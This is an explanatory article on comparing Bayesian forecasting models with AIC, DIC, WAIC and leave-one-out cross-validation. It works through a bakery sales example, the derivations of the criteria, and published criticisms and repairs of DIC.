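# Comparing Bayesian forecasting models with WAIC, leave-one-out cross-validation, AIC and DIC

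## Predictive accuracy and why fit to past data overstates it

A forecaster who has fitted several statistical models to the same data usually wants to know, before new data arrive, which will predict best. Four common criteria use the existing data to estimate how well a fitted model would predict data not used to fit it: the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the deviance information criterion (DIC), the widely applicable or Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), and leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO). They differ in the prediction they score and in how they correct for the advantage any model has in predicting the data used to fit it.

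In *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) say it is impossible in general to estimate predictive accuracy with a method that is accurate and nearly unbiased, works for a wide class of models, and takes little computation beyond the original fit.

### One small forecasting model

Take a bakery with $n$ weeks of sales, $y_1,\ldots,y_n$, counted in hundreds of loaves. Suppose that weekly sales follow a normal distribution around an unknown long-run mean $\theta$, with a standard deviation known to be 1. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which expresses what the forecaster believes about $\theta$ before looking at the sales. It combines the prior with the likelihood $p(y\mid\theta)$, the density of the observed sales for each possible value of $\theta$. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior distribution,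 which expresses what the forecaster believes afterwards:

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}.$$

The denominator $p(y)$ is the evidence, the probability of all the data under the model, averaged over the prior. With a flat prior, the posterior for the bakery is normal with mean $\bar y$ (the average of past sales) and variance $1/n$. After four weeks with average sales of 12, the posterior has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

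A forecast of a new week $\tilde y$ has to allow for two things: sales vary from week to week, and nobody knows $\theta$ exactly. The posterior predictive distribution covers both by averaging the forecast over the posterior:

$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\int p(\tilde y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

For the bakery this works out as a normal distribution with mean $\bar y$ and variance $1+1/n$, which after four weeks is 1.25.

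*Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) explains that few realistic models have such a simple answer, so forecasters simulate. Software draws parameter values $\theta^1,\ldots,\theta^S$ from the posterior, usually a few thousand of them. It most often uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves through the parameter space and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each draw implies its own forecast distribution, and the mean of these distributions estimates the integral above. In a time-series model, each forecast distribution also depends on past observations, but the averaging is the same.

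A plug-in prediction treats one estimate of the parameter, here $\hat\theta=12$, as certain instead of averaging over possible values. For the bakery, this gives a normal distribution with mean 12 and variance 1. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, note that this can be much simpler to compute in complex models, and that one can informally justify it when ignoring parameter uncertainty hardly changes the predictions.

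### The log score

Comparing such forecasts requires a measure of how good each one was. The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or for continuous outcomes the density, that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and the unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

If the bakery sells 12 hundred loaves in the fifth week, the plug-in forecast scores −0.92 and the posterior predictive scores −1.03, because the plug-in distribution is narrower and has higher density near its center. If the bakery sells 15 hundred, the posterior predictive scores higher, at −4.63 against −5.42. This difference of 0.79 nats means that the posterior predictive density at 15 hundred is $e^{0.79}$, or about 2.2, times the plug-in density.

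The log score is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define this by expected scores: if a forecaster believes that outcomes follow some distribution, announcing exactly that distribution gives the best expected score, and announcing anything else gives a worse one. Shading a forecast towards caution or boldness therefore cannot pay on average. (They put a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so that lower is better. Both conventions are in circulation.)

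The log score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome that occurred. The probability a forecast places elsewhere matters only indirectly, because the density must integrate to one and more probability elsewhere leaves less for that outcome. Among smooth scoring rules, the log score is essentially the only one that is both proper and local in this sense, provided there are more than two possible outcomes, a condition that *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) makes explicit.

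Whether locality is a virtue is debatable. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that it is and recommends including the log score in every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts. This is partly because the log score can be interpreted directly in terms of probability, and partly because its ranking of forecasts stays the same under a smooth change of the forecast variable, such as from sales to the logarithm of sales. Rankings under the non-local rules Du considers can change. Waghmare and Ziegel, however, point out that the log score heavily penalizes a forecast with very low density at the outcome, however close the forecast came overall. The continuous ranked probability score, a popular alternative in weather forecasting, gives credit for near misses. The choice of score matters because two proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with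 unlimited data.

What makes the log score natural for comparing models is its link to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If new data really follow a density $f$ and a model forecasts $p$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p)=\int f(\tilde y)\log\frac{f(\tilde y)}{p(\tilde y)}\,d\tilde y=\mathrm{E}_f[\log f(\tilde y)]-\mathrm{E}_f[\log p(\tilde y)].$$

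The first term on the right is the same for every model, so a model with a higher expected log score is closer to the truth in this sense, whatever $f$ is.

The same quantity measures how much accuracy a plug-in prediction loses. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that, when the model and prior are right, the posterior predictive has a better expected score than the plug-in forecast under any strictly proper scoring rule, and that under the log score the gap equals the divergence between the two forecasts. The loss is often small. In one of the paper's examples, the forecasts give probabilities of 0.375 and 0.340 that two future binary outcomes will both be zero, and the gap is under 0.003 nats. For the bakery, the plug-in forecast loses about 0.05 nats on average over four new weeks. The loss matters more when a model has many parameters and little data for each. If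 the model is badly wrong, neither forecast is guaranteed to score better.

Log scores for categorical data can be checked against uniform guessing. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, describes a user whose model for data with 22 categories scored around −461 per observation. Uniform guessing would score $\log(1/22)\approx-3.1$, so the computation was plainly wrong, and the corrected code gave about −2.3. Continuous data have no such benchmark, because densities depend on the units. For example, recording sales in single loaves instead of hundreds would lower every log score by 4.6. Models can be compared safely only when they all predict the same variable in the same units, so that this shift cancels, or after an explicit correction for the change of variable.

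### Scoring new data and old data

The target of the whole exercise is the expected log predictive density, or elpd: the log score that a fitted model would earn on average on new data, summed over $n$ points. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as an average over the true distribution $f$ of the new data:

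$$\mathrm{elpd}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{E}_f\big[\log p(\tilde y_i\mid y)\big].$$

Since $f$ is unknown, nobody can compute this directly. The obvious substitute is to score the model on the data at hand, which gives the log predictive density, or lpd (lppd in some papers):

$$\mathrm{lpd}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid\theta^1)+\cdots+p(y_i\mid\theta^S)}{S}.$$

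The right-hand side shows how to compute it from posterior draws. For each observation, we average its density over the draws and take the logarithm of that average, then sum the results over the observations. The averaging must come before the logarithm, because the log score of the posterior predictive distribution is the logarithm of the average density, not the average of the log densities. If two draws give an observation densities of 0.4 and 0.1, the logarithm of their average is −1.39, while the average of their logarithms is −1.61.

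Both formulas treat the data as $n$ separate points, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a point. *Data partitioning as an essential element in evaluation of predictive properties* (2019) emphasises that ordinary Bayesian inference does not require this decision, because the posterior is the same whether $y$ is treated as one object or a hundred.

The trouble with lpd is that it is too high. The forecaster used these observations to set the parameters and then uses them again to judge the result. The bakery shows how this works. The forecast has its centre at $\bar y$, and $\bar y$ lies in the middle of the past sales because it is their average. Over repeated data sets, the squared distances between the $n$ past sales and $\bar y$ add up to $n-1$ on average. New sales scatter around the true mean $\theta$, which $\bar y$ misses by some amount, so their squared distances from $\bar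 y$ add up to $n+1$. Putting both totals into the log score, Gelman and colleagues find an average excess of

$$\mathrm{E}(\mathrm{lpd})-\mathrm{elpd}=\frac{n}{n+1},$$

with elpd here also averaged over data sets. With four weeks of data, lpd averages −5.32 and elpd −6.12, a difference of 0.8 nats. As $n$ grows the difference approaches 1.

The model in this example is exactly true, but its fit to past data still overstates its predictive accuracy. This overstatement grows with the model's flexibility, and in large samples it is roughly one nat for each parameter that the data alone determine. A forecaster who picks the model with the highest lpd will therefore tend to choose models with more parameters, whether or not those parameters improve predictions.

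Vehtari distinguishes this problem from another that is also called overfitting, in which a complex model predicts new data worse than a simple one. Sensible priors and averaging over the posterior help considerably to prevent that second problem, but scoring a model on its own training data still overstates its predictive accuracy.

### Fit minus a correction

Waiting for new data, or setting some aside at the start, would avoid the problem, at the price of time or of a smaller sample for fitting. The criteria keep all the data and adjust the score. One can write every one of them in the same form:

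$$\text{estimated elpd}=\text{fit to the observed data}-\text{correction}.$$

AIC and DIC measure fit to past data using a point estimate of the parameters, while WAIC uses the log pointwise predictive density (lpd), which averages over the posterior. All three then subtract a correction for testing the model on the data used to fit it. LOO needs no separate correction because it scores each observation with a posterior fitted to all the others, but subtracting its result from lpd gives a number that can be interpreted the same way. Statisticians call the correction the effective number of parameters and use it to measure the model's flexibility. It need not be a whole number, and informative priors tend to reduce it.

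Gelman and colleagues stress that such a correction is at best right on average and can be far off for any particular data set. In the four-week bakery example, lpd varies between data sets with a standard deviation of about 1 nat, which is more than the 0.8 nats the correction has to remove.

Software usually prints AIC, DIC and WAIC on the deviance scale, which is minus two times a log score, so lower is better. An elpd of −6.12 becomes 12.24, and a lead of 4 nats becomes 8. The factor comes from maximum likelihood. Vehtari traces it to the normal model with known variance, where minus two times the log score is the squared error, up to constants, and to a classical test based on the chi-squared distribution. Watanabe's original WAIC did not use the factor, so it helps to check which scale a program uses before comparing its output with other results.

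The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) resembles these criteria, but it approximates the evidence $p(y)$, which is used to compare the probabilities of the models rather than their predictive accuracy. Its penalty for each parameter grows with the logarithm of the sample size. A complicated model can predict well and still have a poor BIC.

### Which new data?

So far "new data" has meant another week at the same bakery. Suppose now that the forecaster has sales from a chain of shops, each with its own mean $\theta_j$. A hierarchical model treats these means as related, by giving them a common distribution whose own parameters $\psi$ the data also inform:

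$$p(y,\theta,\psi)=p(\psi)\prod_{j}\Big[p(\theta_j\mid\psi)\prod_{i}p(y_{ij}\mid\theta_j)\Big].$$

The estimate for a shop with a short record then also uses data from the other shops. The textbook example in O'Reilly's *Hierarchical models* is survival rates of cardiac patients in different hospitals, where one would expect the hospitals' estimates to be related.

The inner product in this formula expresses the model's conditional independence, meaning that once the parameters are known, one observation carries no further information about another. This is easy to confuse with exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the observations stays the same when their order changes. Exchangeable observations need not be independent. A forecaster who does not know $\theta$ learns about week five from week one, although the two are independent given $\theta$. De Finetti's theorem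 connects the two properties. In the version that *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when its members are independent draws from one common distribution that is itself random.

Without one common distribution, sales can be conditionally independent and still not be exchangeable. If each week has its own underlying level of demand and these levels drift, sales can be independent given the levels, but nearby weeks will tend to be more alike than distant ones. In the chain of shops, weeks may be exchangeable within a shop and the shops exchangeable with one another, but swapping individual weeks' sales between shops would change the joint distribution. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), de Finetti treated exchangeability as an expression of what the forecaster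 knows, not as a physical property of the sequence. Sales that are exchangeable to a forecaster who doesn't know their dates may therefore stop being so once the forecaster learns them.

The elpd depends on which new data the model is meant to predict. Suppose that weekly sales vary with a standard deviation of 1 within a shop, that shop means vary with a standard deviation of 2, and that long records have let us estimate everything else precisely. The expected log score is then about −1.42 for another week at a known shop and about −2.22 for the first week at a new one. Both scores come from the same fitted model, and neither is more correct. A second model could easily score better than this one on one task and worse on the other.

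In time series, too, filling in a missing week from the middle of the record is a different task from forecasting next week, even when both use the same model. Aki Vehtari (2018), in *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid*, argues that LOO can be valid or invalid for the same time series, depending on the task, and that the same is true of AIC, DIC and WAIC. Users of those three overlook this more easily because most presentations give a formula for fit and complexity without mentioning a prediction task.

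## AIC and DIC: correcting the fit of a single parameter estimate

AIC and DIC both score a plug-in prediction. Their target is therefore the expected log score of a forecast based on one estimate $\hat\theta(y)$:

$$\mathrm{elpd}_{\hat\theta}=\mathrm{E}_f\big[\log p(\tilde y\mid\hat\theta(y))\big].$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a whole new data set of the same size and from the same source as the observed one. Hirotugu Akaike proposed AIC in 1973. It uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest density. Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit*, adapted the idea to Bayesian models and called the result DIC. The Royal Statistical Society printed their paper with a long discussion that already contains most of the later objections to DIC.

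### Why AIC subtracts one per parameter

For a model with $k$ parameters, AIC estimates the target by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{AIC}}=\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)-k,$$

which becomes $-2\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)+2k$ on the deviance scale. The standard derivation, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection*, compares scores at $\hat\theta$ with scores at $\theta_0$, the parameter value that would predict new data best on average. If the model is right, $\theta_0$ is the true value.

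Past data score higher at $\hat\theta$ than at $\theta_0$, because $\hat\theta$ is the value that fits them best. Near its peak the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic:

$$\log p(y\mid\theta_0)\approx\log p(y\mid\hat\theta)-\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}J\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0).$$

The matrix $J$, called the Fisher information, measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. In large samples $\hat\theta$ has a normal distribution around $\theta_0$ with covariance $J^{-1}$. The quadratic form is then a sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom and mean $k$. The log-likelihood of the past data is therefore on average $k/2$ nats higher at $\hat\theta$ than at $\theta_0$.

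New data have a lower expected log-likelihood at $\hat\theta$ than at $\theta_0$. Expanding their log-likelihood around $\theta_0$ gives a slope term and a quadratic term. The slope term averages to zero, because $\hat\theta$ does not depend on the new data and $\theta_0$ is their best value on average. The quadratic term has the same average size as before, so it lowers the expected log-likelihood of new data by another $k/2$. Since past and new data have the same expected log-likelihood at $\theta_0$, the total expected gap between them at $\hat\theta$ is $k/2+k/2=k$.

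The bakery model's log-likelihood is quadratic, so the result holds exactly even with four weeks of data. On average, the plug-in forecast scores −5.18 on the past four weeks and −6.18 on four new ones, a gap of 1 for one parameter.

The quadratic approximation needs a regular model, meaning one with a single best parameter value in the interior of the parameter space and a smooth log-likelihood that curves downwards in every direction. Treating $\hat\theta$ as normally distributed also needs many observations per parameter. In the discussion of the 2002 paper, Kenneth Burnham recommended adding $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ to AIC when data are scarce. With three parameters and 15 observations, this adds 2.2 on the deviance scale.

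The covariance $J^{-1}$ also requires the model to approximate the process that generated the data well. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) drops this requirement by replacing $k$ with the trace of $J^{-1}K$, where $K$ is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope at $\theta_0$. If bakery sales had a variance of 2 but the model assumed 1, the right correction would be 2, and AIC would subtract only 1. Gelman and colleagues note that forecasters seldom use such extensions because they are unstable and hard to compute.

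Li and colleagues prove that the result also holds when the observations are weakly dependent rather than independent. Their conditions close a gap in the textbook proofs, which had assumed that the error of the quadratic approximation vanishes on average.

For a Bayesian forecast, AIC also requires that the prior be flat or that the data overwhelm it, because AIC describes a forecast that uses the maximum likelihood estimate. Hierarchical models violate this condition by design. In a hierarchical model of a chain of ten shops, the parameter count $k$ could include the ten shop means or only the parameters of the distribution they come from. Maximising the likelihood over the shop means doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it sets each mean to that shop's own average and ignores the common distribution.

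### DIC takes its count from the posterior

DIC makes two changes to AIC. The posterior mean $\bar\theta$ replaces the maximum likelihood estimate, and a quantity computed from posterior draws replaces $k$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{DIC}}=\log p(y\mid\bar\theta)-p_{\mathrm{DIC}},$$

$$p_{\mathrm{DIC}}=2\Big(\log p(y\mid\bar\theta)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p(y\mid\theta^s)\Big).$$

In words, one computes the log-likelihood of the data at the posterior mean, subtracts its average over the draws, and doubles the difference. On the deviance scale this is the mean deviance minus the deviance at the mean. An alternative count uses the variance over the draws:

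$$p_{\mathrm{alt}}=2\,\mathrm{var}_{s}\big(\log p(y\mid\theta^s)\big).$$

Both formulas come from the chi-squared variable in AIC's derivation. With a flat prior and plenty of data, the posterior is normal around $\hat\theta$ with covariance $J^{-1}$. The log-likelihood across posterior draws is then its maximum minus half a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom. The subtracted term has mean and variance both equal to $k/2$, so doubling either gives $k$.

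The two counts part from $k$ when the prior matters. Give the bakery's long-run mean a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $1/m$, which carries as much information as $m$ weeks of sales. The posterior mean is $(m\mu+n\bar y)/(m+n)$, the posterior variance is $1/(m+n)$, and Gelman and colleagues obtain

$$p_{\mathrm{DIC}}=\frac{n}{m+n}.$$

With four weeks of sales, DIC counts 1 parameter under a flat prior, 0.5 under a prior worth four weeks of sales, and 0.1 under a prior worth 36. With a full year of sales, the count under the four-week prior rises to 0.93. Sujit Sahu objected in the 2002 discussion that the number of unknowns in a fixed model should not grow as data arrive. Spiegelhalter and colleagues explain the count as the fraction of the information about $\theta$ that comes from the data rather than the prior, which makes the growth easier to accept.

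AIC does not depend on the prior. Suppose the four weeks average 12 and their squared distances from 12 add up to 3, the expected value under the model. AIC then estimates an elpd of −6.18 under every prior. If the prior is worth four weeks and has its mean at 12, DIC gives −5.68, because there is less overfitting to correct. If the prior mean is 10 instead, the posterior mean moves to 11, where past sales fit worse, and DIC gives −7.68. AIC's estimate is still for a forecast centred at 12, although this forecaster would centre the forecast at 11.

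The variance formula can overcount parameters. In the same example, it gives 0.25 parameters when the prior mean is 12 but 4.25 when the prior mean is 10, although the model has only one. With the prior mean at 10, the posterior lies on the slope of the likelihood, away from its peak, so small changes in $\theta$ change the log-likelihood a good deal. *Toward a robust inference method for the galaxy bispectrum* (2019), a cosmology paper, describes this count as never negative and independent of parameterisation, but meaningful only when priors are non-informative. Gelman and colleagues also find $p_{\mathrm{DIC}}$ more numerically stable than the variance formula.

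*Information criteria for astrophysical model selection* gives cosmologists a practical reason to prefer DIC to AIC. AIC subtracts a full unit for a parameter that the data do not constrain at all, whereas DIC discounts it.

Hierarchical models are where DIC gains most over AIC. For $J$ shops with $n$ weeks each, and a common distribution whose mean is unknown but whose spread is known, the count is

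$$p_{\mathrm{DIC}}=1+(J-1)\frac{n}{m+n},$$

where $m$ is now the number of weeks that the common distribution is worth as a prior for each shop. Take ten shops with four weeks of sales each. If shop means vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the common distribution is worth four weeks and the count is 5.5. If they vary with a standard deviation of 2, it is worth a quarter of a week and the count rises to about 9.5. As the spread shrinks to zero, the count falls to 1.

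Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied DIC to lip cancer counts from 56 Scottish districts. A model with one common risk had 1.0 effective parameters, and a model with a separate risk for each district had between 53 and 56, depending on the point estimate. Treating the district risks as draws from a common distribution reduced the number to about 43, and letting neighbouring districts resemble each other reduced it to about 31. This spatial model had a DIC of about 90, compared with 104 for the model without neighbours, about 110 for separate risks and 383 for a common risk. The ranking was the same under three choices of point estimate. However, the spatial model's 31 effective parameters for 56 observations leave far fewer data per parameter than the theory assumes.

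### Where the point estimate causes trouble

DIC scores a forecast made from a single parameter estimate, but a Bayesian who compares models with DIC will usually forecast with the posterior predictive distribution. In the bakery example with a flat prior, this difference hardly matters. The plug-in fit of −5.18 is higher than the average lpd of −5.32, but the correction of 1 is also larger than the 0.8 required for lpd. The errors nearly cancel, leaving AIC and DIC 0.05 nats below the elpd of the posterior predictive. The match may not be this close when the posterior is wide or far from normal. In a working paper titled *Deviance information criterion for Bayesian model selection*, Li, Yu and Zeng (2017) propose a version of DIC that scores the Bayesian predictive distribution instead. It has a smaller penalty and, in large samples, a lower expected loss.

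DIC also depends on how the analyst writes down the parameters, because the mean of a transformed quantity is generally not the transform of its mean. Suppose two posterior draws of a probability are 0.1 and 0.5. Their average is 0.3, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.25. The model, the posterior and the average log-likelihood over the draws are the same in both cases, but the plug-in prediction changes, and so does DIC.

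This can reverse a ranking. Spiegelhalter and colleagues modelled whether 537 children in Ohio wheezed at each of four ages, with a separate effect for each child. They compared three link functions, the curves that turn a sum of effects into a probability. Lower values are better:

| Link function | DIC, averaging the effects | DIC, averaging the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1415.1 | 1335.3 |
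| Probit | 1411.3 | 1307.3 |
| Complementary log-log | 1405.3 | 1348.1 |

The complementary log-log link ranks first in one column and last in the other. The authors preferred the first column because the likelihood is closer to normal on that scale. They advised caution about all three models, since none explained the data well. They also suggested using posterior medians, which do not have this problem when there is one parameter. Jim Smith, seconding the vote of thanks, replied that medians do not help with several parameters, and that a suitable transformation can move the plug-in deviance anywhere within its range. He advised practitioners, "if you must use a formal selection criterion do not use DIC".

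The count can be negative when the data have a lower log-likelihood at the posterior mean than they have on average over the draws. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an example with one observation from a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, whose centre is either 0 or 3. The prior gives 3 a probability of 10/11. An observation at exactly 0 is ten times as probable under a centre of 0, so the posterior is split evenly and its mean is 1.5, a value with zero probability under both the prior and the posterior. The resulting count is −0.05. The count cannot be negative when the log-likelihood is concave (never curves upwards), because its value at the mean is then at least as high as its average. Spiegelhalter and colleagues regard a negative count as a sign that the prior and data conflict or that the mean summarises the posterior badly. James Hodges, another discussant,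 found negative counts troubling because he interprets complexity as a dimension, and a negative dimension has no meaning.

Mixture models produce much larger failures. Suppose the bakery has equal numbers of quiet weeks, with sales around 10, and busy weeks, with sales around 14. Sales within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood is the same whether the quiet weeks are called "type 1" or "type 2". If half the posterior draws use each labelling, the posterior mean of both centres is 12. The plug-in forecast then has a single peak between the two groups, and its log score is about 1.4 nats per week lower than the mixture's. Over 100 weeks, this makes $p_{\mathrm{DIC}}$ around −270. If the simulation stays with one labelling, the same model and data give a $p_{\mathrm{DIC}}$ near 2.

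Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, trace negative and unstable counts to this kind of switching, which they also find in other forms. A factor model explains several measurements by one hidden variable. Reversing the signs of all its coefficients leaves the likelihood unchanged, so averages over both signs are meaningless. A mixture with more components than the data support can describe the same distribution with one component empty or with two identical, and draws can move between these descriptions.

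Relabelling the draws would give a sensible mean in the bakery example, but it would not make every mixture regular. Where two components coincide, the log-likelihood is flat in some direction, and statisticians call a model with such points singular. The chi-squared approximation fails at these points, so it no longer justifies reading either count as a number of parameters.

Mixture models also require a choice of likelihood. Maria DeIorio and Christian Robert fitted a two-component mixture to 100 simulated observations and computed DIC in three ways, each treating the observations' unknown component memberships differently. The DIC values were 462.6, 457.6 and 447.4, and the effective parameter counts ranged from 2 to 28. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replied that versions that treat membership differently address different prediction questions and may not be comparable. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh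 use the version that Celeux and colleagues labelled DIC<sub>1</sub> in 2006, which is based on the integrated likelihood and so averages over the possible memberships.

### Repairs and replies

Several proposed repairs to DIC still take little computation but avoid the posterior mean. In the 2002 discussion, Martyn Plummer suggested taking two independent posterior draws and computing the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the forecasts they imply for a new data set. This parameter count is never negative and does not depend on the parameterisation. For the bakery it also equals $n/(m+n)$, since the difference between two draws has variance $2/(m+n)$ and the divergence is $n/2$ times the squared difference. Plummer returned to the problem in a 2008 paper, and *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) takes up that paper's alternative definition.

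Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh remove the point estimate from DIC entirely. DIC equals the mean deviance plus the effective number of parameters, and they estimate that number without a point estimate, so they can compute DIC from the deviances of the posterior draws alone. They prove that their version agrees with WAIC in large samples, and in simulations it stays close to WAIC for factor and growth mixture models where the original DIC fails. Li, Yu and Zeng (2019), in *Deviance information criterion for latent variable model*, offer a version for misspecified models, which they describe as a Bayesian TIC.

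Another complaint, made by Plummer in 2002, was that DIC lacked a proper derivation. DIC's creators themselves called their argument heuristic. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Deviance information criterion for Bayesian model selection*, trace the problem to a step that replaced the unknown best parameter value with a random draw from the posterior. This makes a term that should be the same for every model vary between models. They instead average over data sets from the true process, as in the derivation of AIC, and prove that DIC is an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the plug-in forecast's expected loss. The proof requires a smooth likelihood, weakly dependent data and other regularity conditions. It gives DIC a theoretical basis, but only for the plug-in forecast and only for models whose posterior settles around one point, which excludes mixtures.

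Critics also object that DIC selects models that are too large. *Predictive Bayesian model selection* (2011) describes this as a known fault and proposes another criterion. *Bayesian criterion-based variable selection* reports that selection by DIC had a sensitivity of 90–100% but in some cases found the exact set of correct variables only 0–2% of the time, and that larger samples did not help. AIC's arithmetic explains why. In a large sample, adding one useless parameter improves the fit by half a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, and this exceeds the penalty of 1 about 16% of the time. With 25 useless variables that are unrelated to each other, AIC has only about a 1% chance of leaving them all out.

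Spiegelhalter and colleagues were "not greatly concerned" by the failure to find the true model, since they did not believe that any model on the list was true. This is a reasonable answer for a forecaster, up to a point, because a superfluous variable with a coefficient near zero does little harm to predictions, although many such variables together can harm them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues revisited the criticisms and the proposed improvements in a 2014 retrospective, *The deviance information criterion*.

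### When AIC or DIC is enough

AIC suits regressions and simple time-series models with weak priors, a single clear maximum and many observations per parameter. It requires one fit and no simulation. Li, Mallick and colleagues cite Inoue and Kilian's (2006) result that choosing a time-series model by AIC amounts to minimising the squared error of one-step-ahead forecasts under suitable conditions. When Gelman and colleagues applied all the criteria to a small election regression, AIC and DIC were close to WAIC and LOO.

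DIC also works with informative priors and many hierarchical models, provided that the posterior has one peak and is roughly normal. It needs one log-likelihood per posterior draw, while WAIC and LOO need one for every observation in every draw. With 4,000 draws and 10,000 observations, DIC needs 4,000 values, while WAIC and LOO need 40 million. DIC also works when the likelihood does not split into separate terms for each observation or group, as in some spatial models. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh note that WAIC and LOO are not available in such cases.

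Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend computing DIC with several point estimates. In the lip cancer analysis, they also repeated the simulation with new starting values and random seeds, and neither DIC nor its effective number of parameters changed by more than 0.5. If either of these easy checks changes the ranking of the models, the posterior mean is a poor basis for comparing them.

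## WAIC and exact leave-one-out: scoring the whole posterior

WAIC and leave-one-out both score the posterior predictive distribution, which is the forecast a Bayesian would normally issue. Neither uses a posterior mean of the parameters, so relabelling the components of a mixture or transforming a parameter leaves both scores unchanged. Like AIC and DIC, WAIC subtracts a correction from the fit to past data. Leave-one-out refits the model without each observation before predicting it.

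### Computing WAIC

WAIC starts from lpd, the log score of the past data under the posterior predictive distribution, and subtracts one variance for each observation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{WAIC}}=\mathrm{lpd}-p_{\mathrm{WAIC}},\qquad p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{var}_{s}\big(\log p(y_i\mid\theta^s)\big).$$

Computing WAIC requires a table of log densities with one row per posterior draw and one column per observation. For each column, one takes the logarithm of the average density, which is that observation's part of lpd, and subtracts the variance of the log densities. The results are then summed over the columns, and multiplying the sum by minus two puts it on the deviance scale. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, instead divides the sum by $n$ and reverses its sign, which gives a loss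 per observation.

Suppose the bakery's four weeks of sales were 10.5, 12.5, 12.5 and 12.5, which average 12. With a flat prior, the variance for week $i$ is

$$\frac{(y_i-\bar y)^2}{n}+\frac{1}{2n^2}.$$

The week at 10.5 adds 0.59 to the correction and each of the others adds 0.09, for a total of 0.875. The unusual week pulled the posterior furthest towards itself, so its score is the most inflated and needs the largest correction. Subtracting the total from the lpd of −5.32 gives WAIC's estimate of elpd, −6.20.

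DIC's variance-based count instead adds up the log densities first and then takes twice the variance of the total. That variance includes the $n$ variances of the individual log densities and also the $n(n-1)$ covariances between them. These covariances caused the overcounting described earlier, where the prior was worth four weeks of sales and had a mean of 10. The posterior mean is then 11, below most of the sales, so a draw with a higher $\theta$ raises the log density of most weeks at once. Moving the prior mean from 12 to 10 raises DIC's variance-based count from 0.25 to 4.25, but WAIC's only from 0.41 to 0.91. WAIC's count is also less noisy. With a flat prior, a long record and 4,000 independent draws, the simulation error is about 2% of WAIC's count and 6% of DIC's.

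WAIC's correction also adjusts when the model is wrong. If sales have a variance of 2 but the model assumes 1, a year's lpd overstates elpd by 1.96 nats on average. WAIC subtracts 1.97 on average, while AIC still subtracts 1.

There is an alternative correction for WAIC, which compares two averages for each observation:

$$p_{\mathrm{mean}}=2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y_i\mid\theta^s)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p(y_i\mid\theta^s)\Big).$$

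This is DIC's main formula applied point by point, with the posterior predictive density in place of the plug-in density. For the four weeks of sales it gives 0.71. Gelman and colleagues recommend the variance-based correction because its results are usually closer to leave-one-out. "WAIC" without further description means that version.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

Leave-one-out estimates elpd by

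$$\widehat{\mathrm{elpd}}_{\mathrm{LOO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

where $y_{-i}$ stands for all the data except $y_i$. To compute this exactly, one removes the first observation, runs the whole simulation again on the rest, averages the removed observation's density over the new draws, and takes the logarithm. One then puts the observation back and removes the next. This takes $n$ refits. A model that needs ten minutes to fit would take about three and a half days with 500 observations on a single processor. The refits do not depend on one another, and Vehtari notes that running them in parallel can sometimes bring the elapsed time close to that of one fit. It is also possible to approximate all $n$ results by reweighting the draws from the original fit.

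For the four weeks of sales, the model is simple enough to work out each refit by hand:

| Sales | Log score with all four weeks | Variance of log density | WAIC | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | −1.93 | 0.59 | −2.52 | −2.56 |
| 12.5 (each of three weeks) | −1.13 | 0.09 | −1.22 | −1.23 |
| Total | −5.32 | 0.875 | −6.20 | −6.25 |

Without the week at 10.5, the forecast is centred at 12.5 with a variance of 1.33, and that week's log score falls from −1.93 to −2.56. WAIC comes within 0.04 nats of this leave-one-out score without refitting the model. Subtracting the leave-one-out total from lpd gives 0.93 effective parameters.

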